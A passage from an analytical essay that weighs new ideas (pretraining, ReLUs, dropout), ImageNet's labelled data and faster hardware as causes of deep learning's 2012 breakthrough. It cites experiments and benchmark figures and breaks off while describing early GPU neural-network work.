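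The gain was small, however. The network made 125 mistakes on 10,000 digits and the SVM made 140. When the researchers trained the network for another six weeks, its error drifted between 1.12% and 1.31%, a wider range than its lead over the SVM. Simard and colleagues had also reached an error of 0.4% three years earlier with convolution and deformed images. Hinton and colleagues had not yet tried deformed images, partly because their fine-tuning was too slow. They had still shown that a deep, fully connected network could learn well.

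Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2010), in *Why Does Unsupervised Pre-training Help Deep Learning?*, repeated the comparison often enough to rule out luck. They trained networks with one to five hidden layers on MNIST, using up to 400 sets of random starting weights for each design. With pretraining, the error fell steadily from one hidden layer to four, but performance got worse with a fifth. Without pretraining, the error rose after two layers and varied much more from one start to the next, and the researchers could not effectively train networks with five hidden layers.

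### Two explanations of why pretraining worked

Hinton's slides give two reasons pretraining might have helped. It may have made the network easier to train, because the layers already detect sensible features when backpropagation begins and need only small corrections. It may also have reduced overfitting, because most of the information in the final weights comes from the images instead of the labels.

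The labels might contain too little information to train the network. A label that picks one digit out of ten carries about 3.3 bits, so MNIST's 60,000 labels carry about 200,000 bits, far too few to determine 1.7 million weights. An image contains much more information than its label, so a model that has to reproduce images has much more to learn from.

Erhan and colleagues argued for the overfitting explanation. They divided the possible weights into basins, regions within which gradient descent reaches the same solution from every starting point. Compared with using random starting weights, pretraining changes how likely the weights are to start in each basin, but leaves the later training as it was. If it makes them more likely to start in basins whose solutions work well on new images, the network overfits less.

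They also claimed that the benefit did not seem to diminish as the number of labelled examples grew very large. They argued that the first examples have an outsized influence on which basin the network ends up in, and that even millions more labels can't easily move it out. This made pretraining look like a permanent part of deep learning. If they had been right, ImageNet's labelled photographs would not have been enough without pretraining.

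### Speech recognition

Pretraining had an early success in speech recognition. In 2009, Mohamed, Dahl and Hinton pretrained a network with four hidden layers of 2,000 units, then fine-tuned it on labelled speech with backpropagation. Its input was 11 successive frames of sound, each described by 39 numbers. The network's phone error rate (phones are the individual sounds of speech) was 23.0% on the TIMIT benchmark. According to Hinton's slides, the best previous result was 24.4%, which had required averaging several models.

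A much larger gain came in 2011, when the Microsoft team cut the error on an industry benchmark from 24% to about 16%. John Platt, a manager at Microsoft Research and one of Simard's co-authors in 2003, told Communications of the ACM that a clever new idea in speech recognition usually reduces the error by 2% to 5% of its previous value. The TIMIT result, a reduction of about 6%, was close to what such an idea usually achieves. Microsoft reduced the error by about a third, which Platt called "astounding".

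The 2011 system combined labelled and unlabelled data in a deep network, and Platt thought the unlabelled stage, called pretraining, was important. He said that networks with purely random starting weights "would get lost", and that pretraining gave them a shove in the right direction. But neither speech result comes with a figure for the same network without pretraining, so we can't tell how much pretraining contributed to the gain. The gain might have come mostly from using a deep network on a lot of speech. Platt also credited "much more computation and much more data" with making the search for good features easier.

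### Better starting weights

If random starting weights caused the trouble, a better way of drawing them might fix it with less computation than pretraining. *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks* (Glorot and Bengio, 2010) examined the usual rule, which draws each weight uniformly between −1/√n and 1/√n, where n is the number of units in the layer below. A weight drawn this way has variance 1/(3n).

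If the layers are equally wide and the units are still in the nearly straight middle part of their curve, passing the error signal back through a layer of n units multiplies its variance by n·Var(w). Under the usual rule this factor is 1/3, so the typical size of the signal falls by a factor of √3, or about 1.7, at each layer, and by a factor of 9 over four layers. The signal shrinks much more slowly than in the chain of logistic units, but still exponentially with depth.

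The obvious remedy is to make n·Var(w) equal to 1. For the forward pass, n is the number of units in the layer below, n₁, and for the backward pass it is the number in the layer above, n₂. Glorot and Bengio compromised by setting the variance to 2/(n₁ + n₂), which means drawing the weights uniformly between −√6/√(n₁ + n₂) and √6/√(n₁ + n₂). For layers of 1,000 units, this widens the range from ±0.032 to ±0.055.

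They tested the new rule on networks with five hidden layers. Their data included computer-generated images of overlapping shapes and small greyscale ImageNet pictures sorted into ten broad classes.

| Units and starting weights | Shapes | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Small ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, usual rule | 82.61% | 2.21% | 57.28% | 70.66% |
| Tanh, usual rule | 27.15% | 1.76% | 55.90% | 70.58% |
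| Tanh, new rule | 15.60% | 1.64% | 52.92% | 68.57% |

On the shapes, the new rule cut the tanh network's error by more than 40% without extra computation. It did not require a computer newer than 2004, so this is a clear case of an idea producing a gain that might otherwise have required better hardware. On real photographs, however, the rule gained only two or three percentage points, and the networks still got more than half of the test images wrong.

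The experiments also don't fully fit the simple account of vanishing gradients. With tanh units and the usual rule for setting initial weights, the error signal weakened as it passed down through the layers at the start of training, but this pattern soon reversed. Even at the start, the gradients for the weights were about the same size in every layer. Each weight's gradient is the error signal above it multiplied by the output of the unit below, and larger outputs in the lower layers made up for the weaker signal.

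The main problem in the logistic networks was saturation. Early in training, the lower layers' outputs do little to predict the label, so gradient descent pushes the top hidden layer's outputs towards zero. A logistic unit's curve is nearly flat where its output is close to zero, so almost no gradient gets through, whereas tanh is steepest at zero. On the shapes, a network with four hidden layers eventually escaped saturation, but one with five never did.

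The five-layer logistic network learned to classify MNIST digits with an error of 2.21%. Months earlier, researchers at the same university had reported that they could not effectively train plain five-layer networks on those digits. The two groups used different batch sizes and numbers of updates, so the earlier failure was probably due more to how those networks were trained than to the limits of backpropagation.

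AlexNet did not use the new rule. Krizhevsky and colleagues drew every layer's starting weights from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.01, whatever the layer's width. In the convolutional layers, taking n as the number of inputs to each unit, n·Var(w) was between about 0.04 and 0.23, even further below 1 than under the rule Glorot and Bengio had criticised. The comparison is loose, because their analysis assumed units like tanh and AlexNet started some of its biases at 1 to give the ReLUs positive inputs. Still, better starting weights can't explain much of AlexNet's success, despite Hinton's complaint that researchers had once chosen them badly.

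### Rectified linear units

A ReLU outputs max(0, s), so its slope f′ is 1 for any positive sum s and 0 for any negative one. If all the units in the ten-layer chain are active, every f′ in the product is 1, and with weights near 1 the signal reaches the bottom undiminished. An inactive unit blocks the signal, but a wide layer usually has other units that let it through.

The ReLU reached AlexNet indirectly. Krizhevsky and colleagues cite a 2009 paper by Jarrett, Kavukcuoglu, Ranzato and LeCun, which found that the function |tanh(x)|, combined with a form of normalisation and pooling, worked particularly well on the Caltech 101 photographs. They add that the main concern on such a small dataset is overfitting, so this benefit was different from the faster learning they saw with ReLUs. The name came from a 2010 paper by Nair and Hinton, *Rectified Linear Units Improve Restricted Boltzmann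 Machines*, which proposed the ReLU as an improvement to the machines used in pretraining.

A year later, Glorot, Bordes and Bengio reported in *Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks* (2011) that deep networks of ReLUs could do as well without pretraining as with it when they had large labelled datasets. They presented this as a step towards closing the gap between pretrained networks and purely supervised ones.

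Krizhevsky and colleagues measured how much faster a network trains with ReLUs than with tanh units. They trained a four-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with each type of unit, using the learning rate that made each version train fastest. The ReLU network reached a training error of 25% six times faster. They wrote that they could not have experimented with networks as large as theirs using the older units.

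The ReLU's speed advantage over tanh supports the case for new ideas less than it seems to. If tanh had made AlexNet six times slower, its training run would have taken about a month instead of five or six days. Experiments would have been painfully slow, but a patient laboratory, or one with a faster computer, could have managed them. Hinton's estimate that computers were millions of times too slow in 1986 implies that their speed doubled about every 16 months, and at that rate they become six times faster in a little over three years. On this evidence, the ReLU brought the result forward by a few years.

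That conclusion assumes that a tanh network would eventually have reached the same accuracy. Krizhevsky and colleagues did not report the error of a tanh version on ImageNet, though other researchers later ran that comparison.

### Dropout

More computing time can make up for slow learning, but it can't prevent overfitting. A network that has begun to memorise its training images will usually memorise more of them if it trains for longer. Dropout reduces overfitting, while the ReLU speeds up learning, so dropout is the better candidate for an idea that faster hardware could not have replaced.

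AlexNet was very prone to overfitting. Krizhevsky and colleagues point out that a label that picks one class out of 1,000 puts about 10 bits of constraint on the network. The 1.2 million training labels therefore supply about 12 million bits to constrain the network's 60 million parameters.

Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues (2012), in *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors*, proposed dropout as a way to train such networks. For every training example, the computer sets each hidden unit's output to zero with probability one half:

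- during training, z = m · f(s), where m is 0 or 1 with equal probability;
- during testing, z = ½ · f(s), with every unit present.

The factor of ½ keeps the average input to the next layer the same as it was in training.

Besides stopping units from depending on one another, dropout is a quick way to average the predictions of many networks. Researchers already knew that averaging different models' predictions reduces error, but training many large networks takes too long. With dropout, a layer of H units has 2ᴴ possible combinations of active units, all sharing the same weights, and each training example updates one combination. Halving the units' outputs at test time approximates the average of the combinations' predictions. AlexNet used dropout in two layers of 4,096 units each. This roughly doubled the number of training steps needed, so in this case the new idea required more computing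 power.

The dropout paper may contain the best evidence that new ideas were needed. It reports experiments on the 2010 ImageNet competition data, using top-1 error, the share of images for which the first guess is wrong. The table adds results for hand-designed systems and for AlexNet from Krizhevsky and colleagues.

| System | Top-1 error on the 2010 data |
|---|---|
| Hand-designed features, 2010 winner | 47.1% |
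| Hand-designed features, best published before AlexNet | 45.7% |
| Convolutional network without dropout | 48.6% |
| Convolutional network with dropout | 42.4% |
| AlexNet | 37.5% |

In July 2012, a group with the right kind of network and the full set of labelled photographs beat the hand-designed systems only when it used dropout. Without dropout, its network did slightly worse than they did. If no better network was possible without dropout, faster hardware and more data had not been enough.

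The network without dropout may not have been the best possible. It also lacked the two fully connected layers that the other network had, so the 6.2-point difference reflects both dropout and the extra layers. This is partly to be expected, because those layers contain most of the parameters and overfit the most. The same researchers also had good reason to tune the network with dropout more carefully. We don't know how much they could have improved the one without it by changing its size or altering the training images more heavily.

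Dropout also helped in speech recognition, where it cut the error on the TIMIT benchmark from 22.7% to 19.7%. That three-point reduction is more than twice the 2009 pretrained network's lead over the best earlier result.

### What AlexNet's own tests measured

Krizhevsky and colleagues tested several parts of AlexNet separately. Response normalisation makes neighbouring filters compete. If a is a unit's output, its normalised output is

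b = a / (2 + 0.0001 · Σa²)^0.75

where the sum runs over the outputs of about five neighbouring filters at the same position in the image. A strong response from one filter therefore reduces the others.

Pooling replaces a small block of a filter's outputs with their maximum, so the exact position of a feature matters less. Earlier networks usually pooled blocks that didn't overlap, but AlexNet's blocks were three units wide and started two units apart, so they overlapped by one unit.

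| Feature of AlexNet | Gain in top-1 error | Gain in top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU instead of tanh | Not reported; trains several times faster | Not reported |
| Larger network, spread over two GPUs | 1.7 points | 1.2 points |
| Response normalisation | 1.4 points | 1.2 points |
| Overlapping pooling | 0.4 points | 0.3 points |
| Random changes to the colours of training images | Over 1 point | Not reported |
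| Any one of the middle convolutional layers | About 2 points | Not reported |
| Averaging over ten crops of each test image | 1.5 points | 1.3 points |
| Averaging five networks (2012 data) | Not reported | 1.8 points |
| Random crops and mirror images in training | Not reported; substantial overfitting without them | Not reported |
| Dropout | Not reported; substantial overfitting without it | Not reported |

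Adding these gains up could be misleading. On the 2010 data, AlexNet's top-5 error was 17.0%, which was 8.7 points lower than the best published result before it (25.7%). Response normalisation and overlapping pooling together account for 1.5 points and the larger network for 1.2, which might suggest that new ideas and hardware contributed about equally and that something else produced most of the gain.

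The table has no error figures for the features that probably mattered most. Krizhevsky and colleagues estimated that ReLUs were the most important of the architecture's unusual features, ahead of the use of two GPUs, but they measured only the effect of ReLUs on speed. For dropout, they wrote only that the network overfits substantially without it.

Even in a complete table, the losses would not add up to the total gain, because each test removes one feature from a finished network and the result depends on which other features remain. Suppose a larger network gains nothing without dropout because it overfits, and dropout gains nothing in a small network because there is little overfitting to prevent, but together they gain eight points. Removing either one then loses all eight, so the two losses add up to sixteen. If dropout and random cropping instead prevent the same overfitting, removing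 either one alone loses little, and the sum is far too small.

The starting point is also a problem, because no sequence of removals turns AlexNet into the system with 25.7% error, which used Fisher vectors and simple classifiers. Most of the difference between the two could come from something they don't share, such as learning many layers from raw pixels. That idea dates from the 1980s, but it wasn't practical on photographs of this size until computers were powerful enough.

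### Were the ideas new?

The strongest objection to the case for new ideas is that the most celebrated of them, pretraining, turned out to be unnecessary. AlexNet achieved its best-known result on the supplied data without it. For several years before that, Hinton and others had presented pretraining as the solution to the problems of deep networks. In the undated abstract for a talk, *Deep Learning for Images, Soundwaves, and Character Strings*, Hinton says that deep networks had fallen out of favour because labelled data were scarce and the weights were hard to optimise, and that pretraining could overcome both problems.

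By 2015 Hinton had changed his mind about half of this. He wrote in his slides that pretraining is "not necessary for the optimization to work", though it still helps a lot when a network has few labels for its number of parameters. Erhan and colleagues, by contrast, had expected the benefit to last however many labels there were. Hinton's view doesn't refute theirs, because Krizhevsky and colleagues left pretraining out to simplify their experiments and expected that it would have helped. Pretraining did help Google's much larger network on ImageNet, by two to three points.

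Defenders of the new-ideas view can reply that pretraining addressed real problems, and that other new ideas took its place. The ReLU made deep networks easier to train, and dropout reduced overfitting. But if one remedy could replace another, that weakens the claim that any particular one was needed. In his talk abstract, Hinton mentions another possible remedy for the optimisation problem, a more sophisticated optimiser by James Martens, which Sutskever had used to train a network to predict the next character in a text.

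A different objection is that most of the ideas were older than 2004. Fukushima's 1979 network already used convolution, and its units output zero for negative sums, as a ReLU does. In Communications of the ACM, Malik calls the ReLU by an older name, "half-wave rectification".

Schmidhuber makes a similar claim about pretraining. His 1991 system was a stack of recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time. Each network learned, without labels, to predict its next input, and passed up to the next network only the inputs it had failed to predict. The higher networks therefore received a shorter sequence, so ordinary supervised training could handle sequences that had previously been too long. In a 1993 experiment, this allowed learning across 1,200 time steps, which Schmidhuber counts as 1,200 layers. He also cites a 1987 proposal by Ballard for stacks of autoencoders.

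By 1997, Schmidhuber's group had developed LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent network that avoids the vanishing gradient without pretraining. If the vanishing gradient was the fundamental obstacle, one solution was available well before 2004. But LSTM was for sequences, and the networks that recognised photographs in 2012 were not recurrent.

These precedents matter less if we date an idea from when somebody showed that it made a difference, rather than from when somebody first had it. Before 2012, the ReLU was one of a great many published adjustments, most of which are now forgotten. A researcher given a 2012 graphics card in 2004 could have looked up Fukushima's units, but would have had little reason to prefer them to tanh. Researchers discovered that these units speed up the training of large networks between 2004 and 2012, although the function itself is older.

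People who credit faster hardware can imagine running any method published by 2004 on 2012 hardware, including convolution, rectified units, deformed training images and some form of pretraining. A stricter version of the thought experiment allows only the methods a well-informed researcher would have chosen in 2004, which excludes rectified units and probably pretraining. The stricter version seems closer to what people mean when they ask whether faster computers would have been enough, because a forecaster in 2004 could not have assumed that somebody would pick the right old ideas.

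But finding out which ideas matter also takes computing power. To choose settings for their plain networks, Erhan and colleagues tried three layer sizes, five learning rates and four strengths of a penalty on large weights, with ten random starts for each combination. The full grid comes to 600 training runs for each depth, not counting the 400 further starts in the final comparison. Faster processors may have contributed to the new ideas by making such experiments practical.

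Dropout has the best claim to be both new and important, though it too had predecessors. Hinton noted in his slides that Bengio's group had already switched off random inputs when training denoising autoencoders, which learn to restore a damaged image. Erhan and colleagues trace denoising autoencoders to work from 1987. AlexNet relied on switching off half of the hidden units while the network learned from labels, which neither precedent did.

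Even so, dropout may have been only one of several ways to train a large network on 1.2 million labels. Five years later, Malik wrote that dropout was "not so crucial any more" because newer techniques could partly replace it, and that fears of overfitting had been overblown.

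## The case that large labelled datasets made the difference

AlexNet was trained on 1.2 million labelled photographs, whereas collections of labelled images in 2004 held tens of thousands at most. People who credit the data argue that a large network trained on too few examples memorises them and cannot recognise anything new, even with a faster chip or a better training rule. If they are right, a researcher in 2004 with AlexNet's design and two graphics cards from 2012 would still have failed for lack of data.

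### Why a large network needs many examples

AlexNet had 60 million parameters. If it had trained on the 9,000 or so images of Caltech 101, it would have had more than 6,000 parameters per image. With that many, gradient descent can produce a network that labels every training photograph correctly by relying on accidental details, such as the background of one picture, which are of little use on new photographs.

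The gap between ImageNet and the smaller datasets is even wider in bits of label information than in number of images. The table's counts for Caltech 101 and CIFAR-10 include the images reserved for testing.

| Dataset | Images | Classes | Bits in the labels | AlexNet parameters per bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech 101 | 9,000 | 101 | 60,000 | 1,000 |
| CIFAR-10 | 60,000 | 10 | 200,000 | 300 |
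| ImageNet competition, training images | 1.2 million | 1,000 | 12 million | 5 |
| All of ImageNet | 14 million | 22,000 | 200 million | 0.3 |

Once a network labels all its training images correctly and with confidence, the slopes of the error are close to zero, so extra computing power changes little. Dropout makes memorising harder, but it can't supply a rear view of a leopard if no training photograph includes one. Random crops and mirror images, which multiplied AlexNet's training set by 2,048, have the same limit, because every version of a photograph shows the same leopard.

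A dataset of 60,000 images was enough for recognising handwritten digits. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* points out that datasets of that size work quite well for simple tasks, particularly when deformed copies of the images are added, but real objects vary far more, so recognising them takes more images.

Parameter counts are only a rough guide to overfitting. The SVMs in Oxford's 2012 entry had about 270,000 weights for each class, or about 270 million in all, more than four times as many as AlexNet, learned from the same photographs. An SVM limits overfitting by maximizing the gap between classes, so it can overfit less than its number of weights suggests.

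Later experiments measured the benefit of data directly. Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era*, trained networks on up to 300 million images and found that performance on vision tasks rose with the logarithm of the number of images. Each tenfold increase therefore added about the same amount. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017) reports a power law for images, speech and two kinds of text task:

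error ≈ α · n^(−β)

where n is the number of training examples. Better network designs lowered α but left β unchanged. If that holds, data and ideas can replace each other at a price. Were β equal to 0.25, for instance, a new design that halved the error would be worth 16 times as much data.

Both studies used networks from after 2012, and the curves may not extend down to a few thousand photographs. For AlexNet itself, one relevant measurement compares two networks. The first was trained only on the competition's images and had a top-5 error of 18.2%. The second had an extra layer and was trained on all 15 million images then in ImageNet before being trained on the competition's. Its error was 16.6%. Roughly twelve times as many images and the extra layer together reduced the error by 1.6 percentage points. Most of the added images showed classes that weren't in the competition, and more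 images of the competition's classes might have helped more.

### How Li's team built ImageNet

Fei-Fei Li, the computer-vision researcher behind ImageNet, had earlier built Caltech 101. She found candidate pictures for it with Google's image search and checked them herself over a few months, according to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*. The experience convinced her that algorithms did better with larger and more varied data. When she moved to Princeton in January 2007, her office was next to the linguist Christiane Fellbaum's, as Princeton University's *In the hallways of Princeton, a fascination with the human mind* recounts. Fellbaum worked on WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning. Li took ImageNet's categories from it, keeping the roughly 22,000 nouns for things one can see and count.

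Pictures were easy to get by then. Deng, Dong and colleagues (2009), in *ImageNet*, reported that the photo-sharing site Flickr had more than 3 billion images. Image search engines returned at most about a thousand results per query, so the team added related words ("whippet dog" as well as "whippet") and translated the queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. This produced over 10,000 candidate images per category on average, but only about one search result in ten matched the category.

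Researchers were short of reliable labels. One group had already collected 80 million small images from the web in six months, using the search term that found each image as its rough label. Krizhevsky (2009), in *Learning Multiple Layers of Features from Tiny Images*, called those labels extremely unreliable. He had people label 60,000 of the images for CIFAR-10 and another 60,000 for CIFAR-100, three years before he trained AlexNet.

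Li first planned to hire Princeton undergraduates to check the candidates, but she and her student Jia Deng calculated that this would take more than 18 years. They turned instead to Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people around the world do small tasks for pay, and finished in about two years.

Workers saw a set of candidate images with a definition of the category, and marked the images that matched. Since workers make mistakes, several judged each image, and the team varied the number of votes with the difficulty of the category. For every category, at least ten people voted on a random sample of images, which the team used to estimate how likely a given set of votes was to be right. Two votes in favour and none against meant a 97% chance that the image showed a cat, but only an 83% chance that it showed a Burmese cat. Workers then voted on each remaining image until the confidence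 was high enough. A separate group of people later checked 80 categories and found 99.7% of the images correctly labelled.

The 2009 release of ImageNet had 3.2 million images in 5,247 categories, and the collection later grew to 14 million images. The conference put the paper in a poster session, where authors stand beside a printed summary and talk to people who stop to read it.

Colleagues had doubted the project from the start, and one mentor told Li that she had "taken this idea way too far". They objected to the labour involved and doubted that the algorithms of the day could benefit from so many images. The doubt about algorithms had some basis, because a researcher who used a learner of fixed size would have gained little from a million more labels. *A Reflection on Learning from Data* (2021) distinguishes such learners, which stop improving as data grows, from learners that can grow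 with the data.

One of Deng and colleagues' experiments supports both sides. They tested two methods on photographs of 16 kinds of mammal. The simpler method shrank each picture to 32 × 32 pixels and classified it using the labels of the 100 most similar ImageNet pictures. The other compared SIFT descriptors taken from full-size images. Limiting the second method to 100 images per category made it considerably worse, so the extra data helped even a 2009 algorithm. But even with that limit, it beat the simpler method, which used the entire dataset.

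### The age of the algorithm and the age of the dataset

Alexander Wissner-Gross makes a more general argument for data in his Edge essay *Datasets Over Algorithms*. He looked up how old the main algorithm and the main dataset were at the time of each of six well-publicised advances in AI.

| Year | Advance | Age of algorithm | Age of dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | Recognition of spontaneous speech | 10 years | 3 years |
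| 1997 | Deep Blue beats the world chess champion | 14 years | 6 years |
| 2005 | Google's translation from Arabic and Chinese | 17 years | Under 1 year |
| 2011 | IBM's Watson wins the quiz show *Jeopardy!* | 20 years | 1 year |
| 2014 | Google's GoogLeNet recognises objects almost as well as people | 25 years | 4 years |
| 2015 | DeepMind's program matches people at 29 Atari games | 23 years | 2 years |

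The algorithms were about 18 years old on average, and the datasets were less than three. Wissner-Gross hypothesizes that the algorithms had often been published but left unused until a good dataset led researchers to return to them.

Six cases are very few, and only two of them, from 2005 and 2011, fall between 2004 and 2012. He also chose all six because they succeeded. A test of whether new datasets bring advances would also have to count the datasets that led to nothing.

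Dating the algorithm is a bigger problem. Each system used what Wissner-Gross calls a variant of an older algorithm, and he dates the algorithm from its first version. But he dates Watson's documents, which included Wikipedia, from their latest update. Dating both the same way would narrow the gap between the algorithm's age and the data's. The result also depends on which algorithm is considered the main one. For AlexNet, convolutional networks were 23 years old and the competition's photographs were two years old. If dropout was the main algorithm, it was a few months old, newer than the dataset.

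Some of the short gaps between dataset and result were unavoidable. GoogLeNet's achievement was a score on ImageNet, so it could not have come before ImageNet. Likewise, the result from DeepMind's program could not have come before its collection of Atari games. Google gathered its translation text in the same year as its result.

Wissner-Gross gives no figures for hardware. These systems probably ran on fairly new computers, which may well have been as new as the datasets. His comparison is some evidence that big advances don't usually need a completely new family of algorithms, but someone could just as well use it to argue that faster processors made the difference.

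GoogLeNet is also an awkward example because the competition's dataset did not change between 2012 and 2014. The winning error fell from 16.4% to 6.7% over those two years, so a larger dataset did not cause the improvement.

### Three years with the same amount of data

The early competitions come close to a natural experiment, because the 2010 and 2011 winners used hand-designed features and had about as much data as AlexNet. The figures below are from Russakovsky and colleagues, and the error rates are for entries that used only the supplied data.

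| Year | Training images | Teams | Winning top-5 error | Best error with hand-designed features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 1,261,406 | 11 | 28.2% | 28.2% |
| 2011 | 1,229,413 | 4 | 25.8% | 25.8% |
| 2012 | 1,281,167 | 6 | 16.4% | 26.2% |

A large labelled dataset was not enough to produce a breakthrough in 2010. The 11 teams that year had identical training images, but their error rates ranged from 28.2% to 78.7%. Li wrote in her memoir that the winning entry was only slightly better than the best work elsewhere. After the small improvement of 2011, she began to wonder whether the critics had been right that ImageNet was too much for most algorithms.

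Individual teams learned to use the data better. The University of Tokyo's error fell from 44.6% in 2010 to 36.0% in 2011 and 26.2% in 2012, and Xerox's fell from 33.6% to 25.8% in a single year. But by 2012 the three best hand-designed systems were within a point of each other, at 26.2%, 27.0% and 27.1%, which suggests that the approach had little room left to improve.

Results from different years are not perfectly comparable, because the organisers replaced 321 of the 1,000 classes in 2011 and another 90 in 2012, when they added many breeds of dog that are hard to tell apart. This is possibly why Xerox's error rose to 27.1% in 2012. But AlexNet's error on the 2010 data was 17.0%, 11 points below the 2010 winner's, so the change of method and machine made a large difference even on the same photographs and classes.

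Data was therefore not a sufficient cause. These results can't show whether it was a necessary one, because the amount of data was held fixed. To measure the data's contribution, someone would have to train AlexNet on a few thousand of the photographs and see how much worse it performed.

Russakovsky and colleagues compared the effects of more data and newer methods in a related contest, in which programs had to find every object in a picture. The University of Amsterdam's 2013 system scored 22.6% when trained on that year's data and 26.3% when trained on the larger 2014 set. The team's improved 2014 system scored 32.0% on the larger set. More data therefore added 3.7 points, and a year of new methods added 5.7. These figures date from after 2012, when the field already had over a million labelled photographs, and the earlier step from thousands of images to a million could easily have mattered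 more.

### Is the data separate from the hardware?

Someone who credits hardware for the progress might also credit it for the dataset. Digital cameras produced the photographs, cheap storage held them, and the web and its search engines made them easy to collect. All of these depended on better and cheaper electronics. Understanding AI argues that collecting the images would have been hugely expensive before Google and Mechanical Turk.

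The faster graphics cards that trained AlexNet would not have helped a laboratory collect a million labelled images. The web made it easier to find people to do the labelling, but they still had to look at the pictures.

The labels were also easier to obtain than the 18-year estimate suggests. If Li and Deng's figure was for all 14 million images in the finished collection, the same undergraduates could have labelled the competition's 1.2 million in about a year and a half. That would have been expensive, but a determined group could have done it several years earlier if it had found enough pictures. Google's image search already existed when Li made Caltech 101, though it may not have offered over a thousand usable photographs for each of a thousand classes.

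Few people would have thought ImageNet worth the effort. Li has said that before it "people did not believe in data", and her decision to collect far more data than existing algorithms seemed to need was a new idea about how to do research. The dataset thus resulted partly from cheaper electronics and partly from a new idea, though not the kinds people usually mean when they argue about processors and algorithms.

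## How much faster processors became between 2004 and 2012

How much faster processing became between 2004 and 2012 depends greatly on the hardware being compared. A single CPU core became about 4.6 times faster. A graphics card of the kind used to train AlexNet was perhaps 80 times faster than a single 2004 core, and Google's cluster was, in theory, tens of thousands of times faster.

### One CPU core

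Strictly, "CPU speed" means single-thread performance, or how fast one core runs one stream of instructions. Preshing (2012), in *A Look Back at Single-Threaded CPU Performance*, measured it with results from SPEC, a set of standard test programs that companies run on their machines. He collected 5,052 results spanning 17 years and 715 CPU models, and rescaled them because SPEC had replaced its programs twice in that time.

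Mainstream performance rose by a factor of about 4.6 in the eight years from January 2004, or 21% a year. In the previous eight years it had risen by a factor of 28, or 52% a year. If the earlier rate had continued, a core in 2012 would have been six times as fast as it was.

These figures are for whole-number arithmetic, but neural networks use floating-point arithmetic. The slowdown was even sharper on SPEC's separate floating-point test, where performance grew by 64% a year before 2004 and by the same 21% a year afterwards.

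The figure of 4.6 is approximate because Preshing drew the trend line by eye through the results for popular desktop chips. Some compilers also automatically spread a program over several cores, which inflates a score meant for one core. Preshing removed the six test programs that seemed to benefit most, and found that putting them back made little difference to the trend.

Others thought single-core performance grew even more slowly. Preshing quotes Bill Dally of Nvidia, who estimated growth of about 5% a year, which would make a core only 1.5 times as fast after eight years. A graph by Chuck Moore of AMD suggested that single-thread performance had recently fallen. Nvidia sold graphics processors and AMD was designing its newest chips for programs that use many cores, so neither company had much reason to emphasize single-core gains. The estimate also depends on which company's chips one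 counts, since Intel made most of the gains after 2004.

### Why clock rates stopped rising

The Pentium 4 on Preshing's trend line for February 2004 ran at 3.2 GHz, or 3.2 billion clock cycles per second. A Pentium from June 2011 ran at only 2.9 GHz but was 3.9 times as fast on the tests, because it did more work in each cycle.

Until the early 2000s, manufacturers could raise the clock rate every time they made transistors smaller, without the chip running hotter. Engineers call this Dennard scaling, after Robert Dennard of IBM, who described it with colleagues in 1974. The power that a transistor uses to switch on and off is roughly

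P = C · V² · f

where C is its capacitance (how much charge it stores per volt), V is the voltage and f is the clock rate. Suppose every dimension shrinks by a factor of 1.4. Then C and V both fall by 1.4 and f can rise by 1.4, so P falls by 1.4², or about half. The transistor also takes up half the area. Twice as many fit on the chip, they all run 40% faster, and the chip uses no more power than before.

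This stopped working when designers could no longer lower the voltage. A transistor built for a very low voltage never switches off completely, and the current that leaks through it grows steeply as the voltage falls further. If V stays fixed while C falls by a factor of 1.4 and f rises by the same factor, each transistor uses as much power as before, so a chip with twice as many transistors produces twice the heat in the same area.

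Manufacturers responded by keeping clock rates roughly constant and using the extra transistors for more cores. In May 2004 Intel cancelled its latest single-core project to concentrate on multicore chips. Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009) wrote in *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors* that clock speeds had begun to hit a power limit and that most of the growth in processing power came from combining several cores.

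### More cores and wider vectors

A program has to be able to divide its work before it can benefit from more cores. If a share s of the running time consists of steps that must follow one another, N cores speed the program up by

1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

If 10% of a program's work cannot be split between cores, then by Amdahl's law four cores make the program 3.1 times faster, and no number of cores can make it more than ten times faster.

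Training a neural network looks hard to split across cores, because each change to the weights depends on the one before. Raina and colleagues note that linear SVMs are easy to run on several cores, since each core can take its own share of the examples, but that dividing the examples this way works badly for pretraining. The alternative is to divide up the arithmetic inside each step, which helps only if each step has enough of it. In their tests, a second core made pretraining 13% faster for a network with 600,000 weights and 85% faster for one with 37 million.

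CPUs also have vector instructions, which apply the same operation to several numbers at once. Intel's Core i7-960 had four cores and ran at 3.2 GHz, the same clock rate as the Pentium 4 of 2004. According to *Debunking the 100X GPU vs. CPU Myth* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2010), its four cores could do at most 25.6 billion FLOP/s with ordinary instructions and 102.4 billion with vector instructions that handled four numbers at a time. A program that used all four cores and vector instructions could therefore run up to 16 times faster than one that used a single core and handled one number at a time.

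Neural networks can use nearly all of this. Computing a layer's sums for a batch of examples amounts to multiplying two matrices, and the Core i7 reached 94 billion FLOP/s on matrix multiplication, 92% of its peak. Only part of the factor of 16 was progress since 2004, because the Pentium 4 already had vector instructions. Intel widened them to eight numbers in 2011.

### Graphics cards before CUDA

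The first experiments with neural networks on GPUs date from the start of the period. Oh and Jung (2004), in *GPU implementation of neural networks*, used an ATI Radeon 9700 Pro to speed up a text-detection system. They collected many input and weight vectors so that the card could multiply whole matrices instead of one vector at a time. Their preliminary results showed a 20-fold improvement.

Steinkraus, Buck and Simard (2005), in *Using GPUs for Machine Learning Algorithms*, moved the whole training procedure onto a card. They wanted to speed up handwriting recognition at Microsoft, where training took one to three weeks per language. Graphics cards at that time could only draw triangles, so the programmers had to present every calculation as a picture:

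1. They stored the inputs and weights as textures, the images that a game wraps around its objects.
2. They told the card to draw a rectangle with one pixel for every four numbers in the result.
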